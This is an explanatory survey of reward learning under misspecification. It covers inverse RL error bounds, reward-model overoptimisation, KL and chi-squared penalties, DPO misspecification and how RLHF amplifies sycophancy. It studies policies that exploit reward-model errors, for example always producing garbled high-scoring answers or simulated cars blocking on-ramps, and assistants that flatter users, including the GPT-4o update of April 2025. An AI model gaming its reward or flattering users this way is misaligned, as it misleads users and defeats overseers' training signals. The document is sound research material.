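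With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing the losses of the true and learned rewards. The learner's loss is the average of −log(probability) over the person's choices, and no model can bring it below its value for the person's true probabilities. Under the learner's model, the true reward's loss exceeds this minimum by exactly the KL divergence. The learned reward has the lowest loss the model can reach, so its loss lies between the minimum and the true reward's loss, and the two rewards' losses differ by at most the KL divergence. If the loss curves upwards by at least c, a reward at distance d from the learned one has a loss at least ½cd² higher. The distance between the true and learned rewards is therefore at most √(2KL/c), where KL is the KL divergence.

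With random flips, the bound can be close to the actual error. For a true reward difference of 1 with 20% flips, the KL divergence is 0.020. If reward differences lie between −1 and 1, c is 0.197 and the bound is 0.21, while the actual squared error is (1 − 0.57)² = 0.19. For the person who fears the cliff, the KL divergence is 2.3, more than a hundred times larger. The theorem guarantees little in that case because the learner's model describes the person badly.

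For false beliefs about the environment, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by a constant times the largest error in the believed probabilities. This constant can be very large. It is 75,000 in their grid worlds, which have five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a discount factor of 0.98 (each step's reward counts 98% as much as the one before).

Their experiments went far better than this suggests. They simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping, cared too little about the future or were still learning, and small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the reward it inferred. They also recorded ten people playing a lunar-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity, and had the learner infer where the landing pad was. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the recorded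 play. But in all these tests the learner had only one unknown number to find, so there were few wrong explanations it could adopt.

Log-concavity is also hard to guarantee. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-cell grid in which moving up is the best action for low and high values of the reward parameter, but not for values in between.

### Errors that a learner cannot tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow any reward function and look at the worst case. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones, and most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Numerical distance would be unsuitable because a very small reward and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

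For Boltzmann rationality, they find that the learned reward is guaranteed to lie within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person acts exactly like a Boltzmann-rational chooser whose reward lies within ε of the true one. A wrong value of β always meets this condition, because changing β has the same effect as rescaling the reward. But if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about how the person thinks the environment works, it cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5, however small the mistake.

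To see why the discount factor matters, suppose a person's factor is 0.99, and the reward for entering some state is raised by 990 while the reward for leaving it one step later is cut by 1,000. The two changes cancel out for this person, so a learner cannot tell from their behaviour whether the changes were made. For anyone with a factor of 0.98, the changes make entering that state more attractive by 990 − 980 = 10. Scaling up both changes in proportion can make this distortion as large as one likes.

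False beliefs have a similar effect. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a person believes that a step to the right on a slippery grid is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person acts the same way under either. On firm ground every step goes straight, and the best direction under one reward is the opposite of the best direction under the other.

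These results are compatible with the reassuring theorem because the counterexamples violate its assumptions. Adding 990 and subtracting 1,000 leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction, c is zero, and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data determine a single reward.

The two papers also count errors differently. If a person is nearly indifferent between two policies, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the ranking the learner infers. The reward hardly changes numerically, but Skalse and Abate may count the reversal as the largest possible error.

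So the risk depends heavily on which rewards the learner can represent. A learner that estimates a few parameters, each with its own visible effect on choices, is close to the situation in the positive theorem. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could remove some of their counterexamples, provided the true reward is not excluded. Learning the model of the person along with the reward is not a general solution. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the reward from the model of the person using one dataset.

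### Summed reward and regret

People may also judge by a different standard from the one the learner assumes, even if they make no mistakes. Most reward learners assume that people choose between short clips of behaviour by comparing the total reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

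They illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so the rewards add up to zero. In the second, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall, which incurs a small penalty. The first clip therefore has the higher sum of rewards, but the second is better when judged by regret.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had first learned the rewards in a delivery game. The regret model predicted their choices better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. A coin toss would score 0.69. The regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model 54%, so neither model describes people closely. The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when data were scarce,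 but both models led to them with enough comparisons.

With unlimited comparisons, a learner that correctly assumes people judge clips by regret can find the best policies, but one that correctly assumes they judge by summed reward sometimes cannot. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy. For example, if each step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches its goal, adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then to never reach the goal.

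*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people compare regret but the learner assumes they compare summed reward, the learner mistakes the negative regret of each action for its reward. If it learns these values exactly, the policy that maximises their sum still takes the best action in every state, because that action scores 0 and all others score less. But if estimation errors give some loop of steps a positive total, a policy that maximises the sum may repeat the loop forever. Knox and colleagues therefore prefer a policy that takes the highest-scoring action in each state.

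The opposite mistake can do harm even without estimation errors. Suppose people compare clips that are one step long by their summed rewards. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while action B gives 0 but leads to a state that gives 10. People prefer the clip of A, and a learner that assumes they compare regret infers that A is the better decision. Its policy then takes A and gets a total of 1 instead of 10. The problem disappears if the clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, because the summed rewards then include all the consequences and the two standards agree.

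### Feedback that is biased in some contexts

Raters may also be reliable on most questions and biased on a few, for instance if they favour answers that agree with them about politics. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how many queries a learner needs when feedback is biased in a fraction α of contexts. There are two possible true rewards, which differ only in those contexts. A label there favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε under one reward and ½ − ε under the other. Elsewhere the labels are coin tosses. If γ is the cost of acting on the wrong reward, the paper's lower bound on the worst-case expected loss after n queries is

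(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

For small ε, κ is about 8ε². Gaikwad then adds a calibration oracle, which identifies the biased contexts. The learner takes a majority vote over the labels from those contexts, and the paper concludes that this brings the expected loss down to η within

ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

queries. Suppose 5% of contexts are biased, ε is 0.1, and the aim is to reduce the loss to 1% of γ. By these formulas, a learner without the oracle needs at least 794 queries, and the procedure with the oracle takes up to 4,605. Both numbers grow as 1/(αε²), so the comparison does not show that the oracle saves any queries. The lower bound even applies to a learner that already knows which contexts are biased, since they are the same under both rewards.

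A more serious problem is that the way the labels are defined can give them the same distribution under two rewards that disagree about which action is better. Suppose ε = 0.1, and action A is better under one reward and B under the other. A gets 60% of the labels when it is better, and also when B is better, because B then gets only 40%. No number of queries can tell the two rewards apart, and the majority vote always picks A, even when B is better.

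The oracle shows where the bias is but not its direction. As with Li and Cai's supervisors, finding the direction requires information from outside the labels, such as true outcomes in some of the biased contexts. If Gaikwad's two rewards are the only possibilities, one reliable outcome is enough to determine the direction.

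## A policy optimised against an imperfect reward model

Even if people choose exactly as the learner assumes, a reward model trained on their choices will have some errors. Engineers usually test it on comparisons held back from training, and a good result means the model is accurate on answers like those in the data. But training a policy against the model changes the answers that the model has to score. The policy learns to produce more of whatever scores highly, including kinds of answer that the test data hardly covered and that the model overrates.

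Training a policy against a reward model moves the policy towards the reward model's errors, whereas the input shift for the biased teacher's linear student was unrelated to the teacher's errors. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call the outcome an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has a low average error but the policy that maximises its score loses much of the true reward.

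Suppose a chatbot can give three kinds of answer to a prompt.

| Answer | Share at the start | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thorough | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Garbled | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The reward model's average error is 0.1% × 2 = 0.002. If testers draw pairs of different answers from the starting policy, the model ranks 99.6% of these pairs correctly. The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.70. The policy that maximises the reward model's score always gives the garbled answer, so its true reward is 0, the lowest possible.

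### How small the error has to be

Fluri and colleagues measure a policy's loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error and loss, if every reward model with at most that error leads to a policy with less than that loss.

Their first result is reassuring. If the data cover every possible answer, a small enough error guarantees a loss as small as one likes. With a single prompt, the reason is simple. For a bad answer to look best, the reward model must overrate it, underrate the best answer, or both, by a total of at least the gap between their true rewards. Each of these errors counts towards the average in proportion to the answer's share of the data. In the example, a loss of one half therefore requires an average error of at least 0.1% × 0.5 = 0.0005, and any smaller error rules it out. For tasks with many steps, Fluri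 and colleagues prove that a loss below L is certain if the average error, as a share of the range of the true reward, is below

(1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (share of the rarest state and action) × L

Here R is the reward for one step, J is a policy's total reward, and γ is the discount factor. They also show that the bound could be looser by at most a factor of √2.

This guarantee is useless for language models because it depends on the probability of the rarest action. An answer of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The average error would have to be about that small, and no test could confirm that.

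The second result starts from a fixed error, say 0.001. Suppose a bad policy's actions make up less than 0.1% of the data. A reward model could give all of them the highest score and be right about everything else, and its average error would still be below 0.001. If there are at least a thousand bad policies with no actions in common, at least one of them must make up 0.1% of the data or less, whatever data the engineers collect, so no data distribution is safe. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with harmful answers to dangerous questions. A chatbot could write these in many languages and styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data can't contain many examples of every style.

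These worst-case results show that a reward model can have low error and still be harmful, but they do not establish how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model.

### What a KL penalty changes

Under the usual KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). The table shows the result for the three answers.

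| β | KL divergence | Average score | True reward | Garbled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 98% |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near β = 0.3 and then collapses. This decline is called overoptimisation. An engineer who sees only the scores cannot locate the peak.

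A strong penalty can also fail. If the reward model scored the garbled answer at 10 instead of 2, its average error would still be only 0.01, and it would rank the same pairs correctly. But at β = 1, the best policy would give garbled answers 91% of the time and have a true reward of 0.07.

The protection is limited because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. For the policy to choose an answer with starting probability p, the reward model has to overrate it by roughly β × log(1/p). An error of that size adds p × β × log(1/p) to the average error. So the rarer a bad answer is, the smaller the average error needed to make the policy choose it. At β = 1, this is 0.007 for an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.000014 for one in a million.

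Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed β and any fixed error in predicting people's choices, comparisons sampled from the starting policy are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that is rare enough. They expect this to hold for real language models, which give most of their probability to a tiny fraction of all possible answers. But if the data cover every prompt and answer and the error is small enough, the penalised policy is sure to be better than the starting one, unless the starting policy was already the best under the penalty.

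In practice, a KL penalty often helps. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning with this penalty raised results from 12.8% to 16.9% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 20.6% to 27.6% for one with 1.5 billion, and from 26.3% to 52.8% for one with 3 billion. Without any restraint, the gains were mostly modest. The paper's method, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the policy's weights have a large effect, usually did better than the penalty.

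### Proxies that are good only near the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they are used to seeing. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

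One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

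If r is the correlation under the starting policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the starting policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the ratio of new to starting probabilities, averaged over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to behaviour that used to be rare. For a chatbot that always gives the garbled answer, χ² is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9.

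In the chatbot example, r is 0.97. For the policy with β = 0.3, the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.837, close to the actual 0.844. For the policy that always gives the garbled answer, it guarantees only −0.01. But r depends on the true reward. An engineer could estimate it by having people judge 100 answers from the starting policy, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 would be garbled. In that case, the correlation would appear perfect, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

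Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings, including a chatbot for which a larger reward model served as the true reward. Without a penalty, the chatbot's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose instead to 16.81 with a KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small, given that results with the KL penalty varied by 0.27 between runs. These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, which can be found only with access to the true reward.

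The choice of what to penalise mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalising changes in the individual doses did not help, because slightly lower doses added up to dangerous glucose levels, and the true reward was about −73 to −75, compared with −72.6 for the starting policy. Penalising changes in how often the patient was in each state and received each dose raised the true reward to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

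### The first measurements of overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure carefully how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold score as the true reward.

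They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

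where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. The second falls more slowly and loses the gain at 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

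The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a muddled answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

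The peak rose smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* hardly changed as reward models got larger, while *b* fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones clearly improved the model. Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones before they began to improve. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may be peculiar to their set-up, since it contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

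A larger policy started out better than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

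Purely random errors in the reward model could not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both with Gaussian distributions. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average true reward then rises with that score at a rate of

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of true reward. True reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

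The experiment defines the gold model as the true reward, so it leaves out any difference between the raters' labels and what people really want. If human raters share a bias, such as a preference for answers that agree with them, the policy can lose true reward even when the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

### How far to optimise with a given number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, derives one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The learner sees M comparisons between pairs of answers, and its policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from a starting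 policy that ignores the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain has two limits, one set by K and the other by M. The best of N independent Gaussian draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Picking the best of N answers takes a KL divergence of roughly log N, so a budget of K allows a gain of about σ√(2K). The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The learner has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of these 2pM.

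For large budgets, a policy can come within a factor of √2 of this limit. One way is to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and choose the highest-ranked relevant one. This also holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, although it may take more comparisons for the limit to be a good guide.

The recommended KL budget therefore grows like log(pM). With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the second limit is at a KL divergence of 7.6 and a gain of 3.9σ. With a million, it is at a KL divergence of 14.5 and a gain of 5.4σ. So a thousand times as much data justifies roughly doubling the KL divergence and raises the largest possible gain by 38%. In best-of-n sampling, n should grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

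The model explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it turns into a loss. Its proxy is the average true reward of each answer given the comparisons, and if that average is correct, maximising it cannot lower the true reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model with systematic errors on unfamiliar answers.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

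However, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and the tests did not distinguish the two fits for this proxy. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) was significantly better. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sampled answers by exp(score/β), which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train any policies or collect human judgements. Their fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the recommended KL budget only indirectly.

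### New labels for the answers that the policy moves to

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is an inefficient way to correct errors on rare answers. In the chatbot example, if the engineers labelled 100 more answers from the starting policy, probably none would be garbled. If they first trained a policy with β = 0.2 and then labelled 100 of its answers, about 25 would be garbled, and the reward model could learn to score them correctly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of true labels before optimisation begins, and finds that the loss of true reward depends on which answers are labelled.

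Many developers repeat the cycle, retraining the reward model on answers from the latest policy. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds b × d × log k to the final gain. Repeating the cycle reduces only the part of the error that b describes and leaves the part captured by a, such as random error in the reward model. They had not tested the estimate, and it must fail for very large k, because each round then covers a very short distance, where the formula for reinforcement learning does not hold.

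Better labels and limits on optimisation address different problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward, and that even an improved reward can fail under strong optimisation.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A reward model can also be a poor teacher because it trains the policy too slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the reward model is perfectly accurate, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on the differences between them.

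Consider a policy with a separate adjustable weight for each answer. Leaving aside the KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes the weight of each answer at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its score − average score)

A reward model that scores the plain answer at 0.99 and the thorough one at 1 ranks them correctly, but it pushes the policy towards the thorough answer with only a fiftieth of the force of a model that scores them at 0.5 and 1. Razin and colleagues summarise these differences by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among the policy's current answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result covers any reward, including the true one.

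A reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can teach a policy faster than a perfect reward model can, if it gives a very high score to one good answer that the policy sometimes produces. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a policy learns almost nothing from a reward model that separates only answers the policy never gives.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing the order of the answers. All had the same overall scale. The table shows four of the six and the true reward itself.

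| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first two passes through the prompts, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The exact correlations mean little because there were only six models, and one of them was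 built to be accurate and slow.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. When the policy was trained on a proxy reward, the true reward levelled off earlier than without one and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised the proxy score the most, but that model was inaccurate and the true reward did not improve. In best-of-n sampling, where no training takes place, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

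### Direct preference optimisation as a misspecified estimator

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

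DPO can also fail with unlimited, perfectly clean comparisons, as Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show. Every policy has an implicit reward, which for each answer is

β × log(new probability / starting probability)

DPO chooses the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If the policy could assign any probabilities to the answers, the result would be the same as training a perfect reward model and then optimising against it with a KL penalty. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only some reward functions. When the true reward is not one of them, DPO finds the closest one it can express, weighting each pair of answers by its number of comparisons.

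Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the danger with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first wins 73% of them, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 1/β. The table gives the results for β = 1.

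| Method | Share of the best answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | 51% | 2.20 |
| Accurate reward model, then optimisation | 66% | 2.42 |

The first DPO policy is worse than no training, even though every comparison is sampled from people's actual preferences. More data in the same proportions would not change this. Training a reward model first avoids the problem here, because the reward model can represent all three rewards and optimisation then searches for the best compromise among the probabilities the policy can express.

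Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each answer in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty keeps them from also absorbing the part that should change the policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this leads to the right policy when β is large, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Training an 8-billion-parameter language model on general preference data raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions across many subjects from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the same set of questions, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The experiments do not include a policy trained with a separate reward model, so they do not show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from misspecification.

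## An assistant trained on ratings that favour agreement

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. One likely source is the ratings used in training. If raters like agreement for its own sake, a reward model learns this preference along with their judgement of quality, and a policy trained on its scores may agree with users more often than it did before that training.

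### From the raters' bias to the assistant's answers

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. One answer agrees, and the other explains that muscle does not turn into fat. The agreeable answer's true reward is lower by 1, but the raters' bias adds 1.5 to its apparent reward. They therefore choose as if it were better by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick it 62% of the time, compared with 27% without the bias. A reward model trained on enough of these choices scores the agreeable answer 0.5 higher than the correct one.

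If the starting policy gives the agreeable answer 10% of the time, the odds of that answer are 1 to 9. Training under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies these odds by exp(0.5/β), which is 1.65 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained policy gives it.

| KL weight β | Raters without the bias | Raters with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 15% |
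| 0.5 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 94% |

A smaller bias would do much less harm. If the bias were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the truthful answer would still score 0.1 higher, and at β = 0.1 the share of agreeable answers would fall to 4%. Bias slows the improvement when it is smaller than the true difference in quality and reverses the direction of training when it is larger.

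Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help, because the reward model already predicts these raters perfectly.

### The condition for a drift towards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement in general. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the reward model's score. The best policy under the KL penalty reweights every answer by exp(r/β). With all averages taken over the starting policy's answers, the share of agreeing answers becomes E[A exp(r/β)] / E[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting the starting share, E[A], gives

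change in share = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and its average among correcting ones. Agreement increases exactly when this difference is positive. In the example at β = 1, the share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.65/1.065 = 0.055, from 10% to about 15%.

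When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is roughly p(1 − p)/β times the gap in average score, and the average scores determine its direction. When β is small, the highest scores matter most and can reverse that direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of the correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. At β = 1, agreement rises from 10% to 20%. At β = 0.1, it almost disappears, because the policy nearly always gives one of the few high-scoring corrections. A few unusually high-scoring agreeing answers would have the opposite effect.

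Shapira and colleagues point out that a policy confident in its answer should change little, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Strong optimisation weakens this protection. In the muscle example, a policy that initially agreed 0.1% of the time would agree 13% of the time at β = 0.1.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar condition, but it depends on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. If agreeable answers score higher than truthful ones, whether by 0.001 or by 0.5, the top-scoring of 16 answers is truthful only if all 16 are, which happens 19% of the time.

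### From comparisons to scores

When raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, do not affect this gap.

Agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10%, which are absurd, each win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so mild optimisation reduces agreement.

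If the raters' choices do not fit the model, their bias guarantees a gap in the fitted scores in the same direction only if it is large relative to the fitting error. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07.

They suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeable answer seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's misconception. The second reason leads them to conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts.

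### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from a model told to be accurate. They scored the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

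They then let a different language model write its own answers and picked the highest-scoring one. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the first test had found a higher score for agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably also made the tone warmer and more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. This is less of a problem in the second test, because the model received no instruction to agree or disagree.

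### A penalty that stops the drift

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level is

β × log(average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers / the same average among correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. They prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting one, the policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce.

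In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.5 at every β. This makes the two scores equal, so the policy keeps giving the false answer 10% of the time. Unbiased raters would have lowered this share, and matching them would require a penalty of 1.5, equal to the whole bias. Finding that number requires questions with known answers.

The penalty also requires a way to detect agreement and a way to tell which users are wrong. An assistant can agree implicitly or through selective framing, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling.

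### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an assistant becoming too agreeable is the update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

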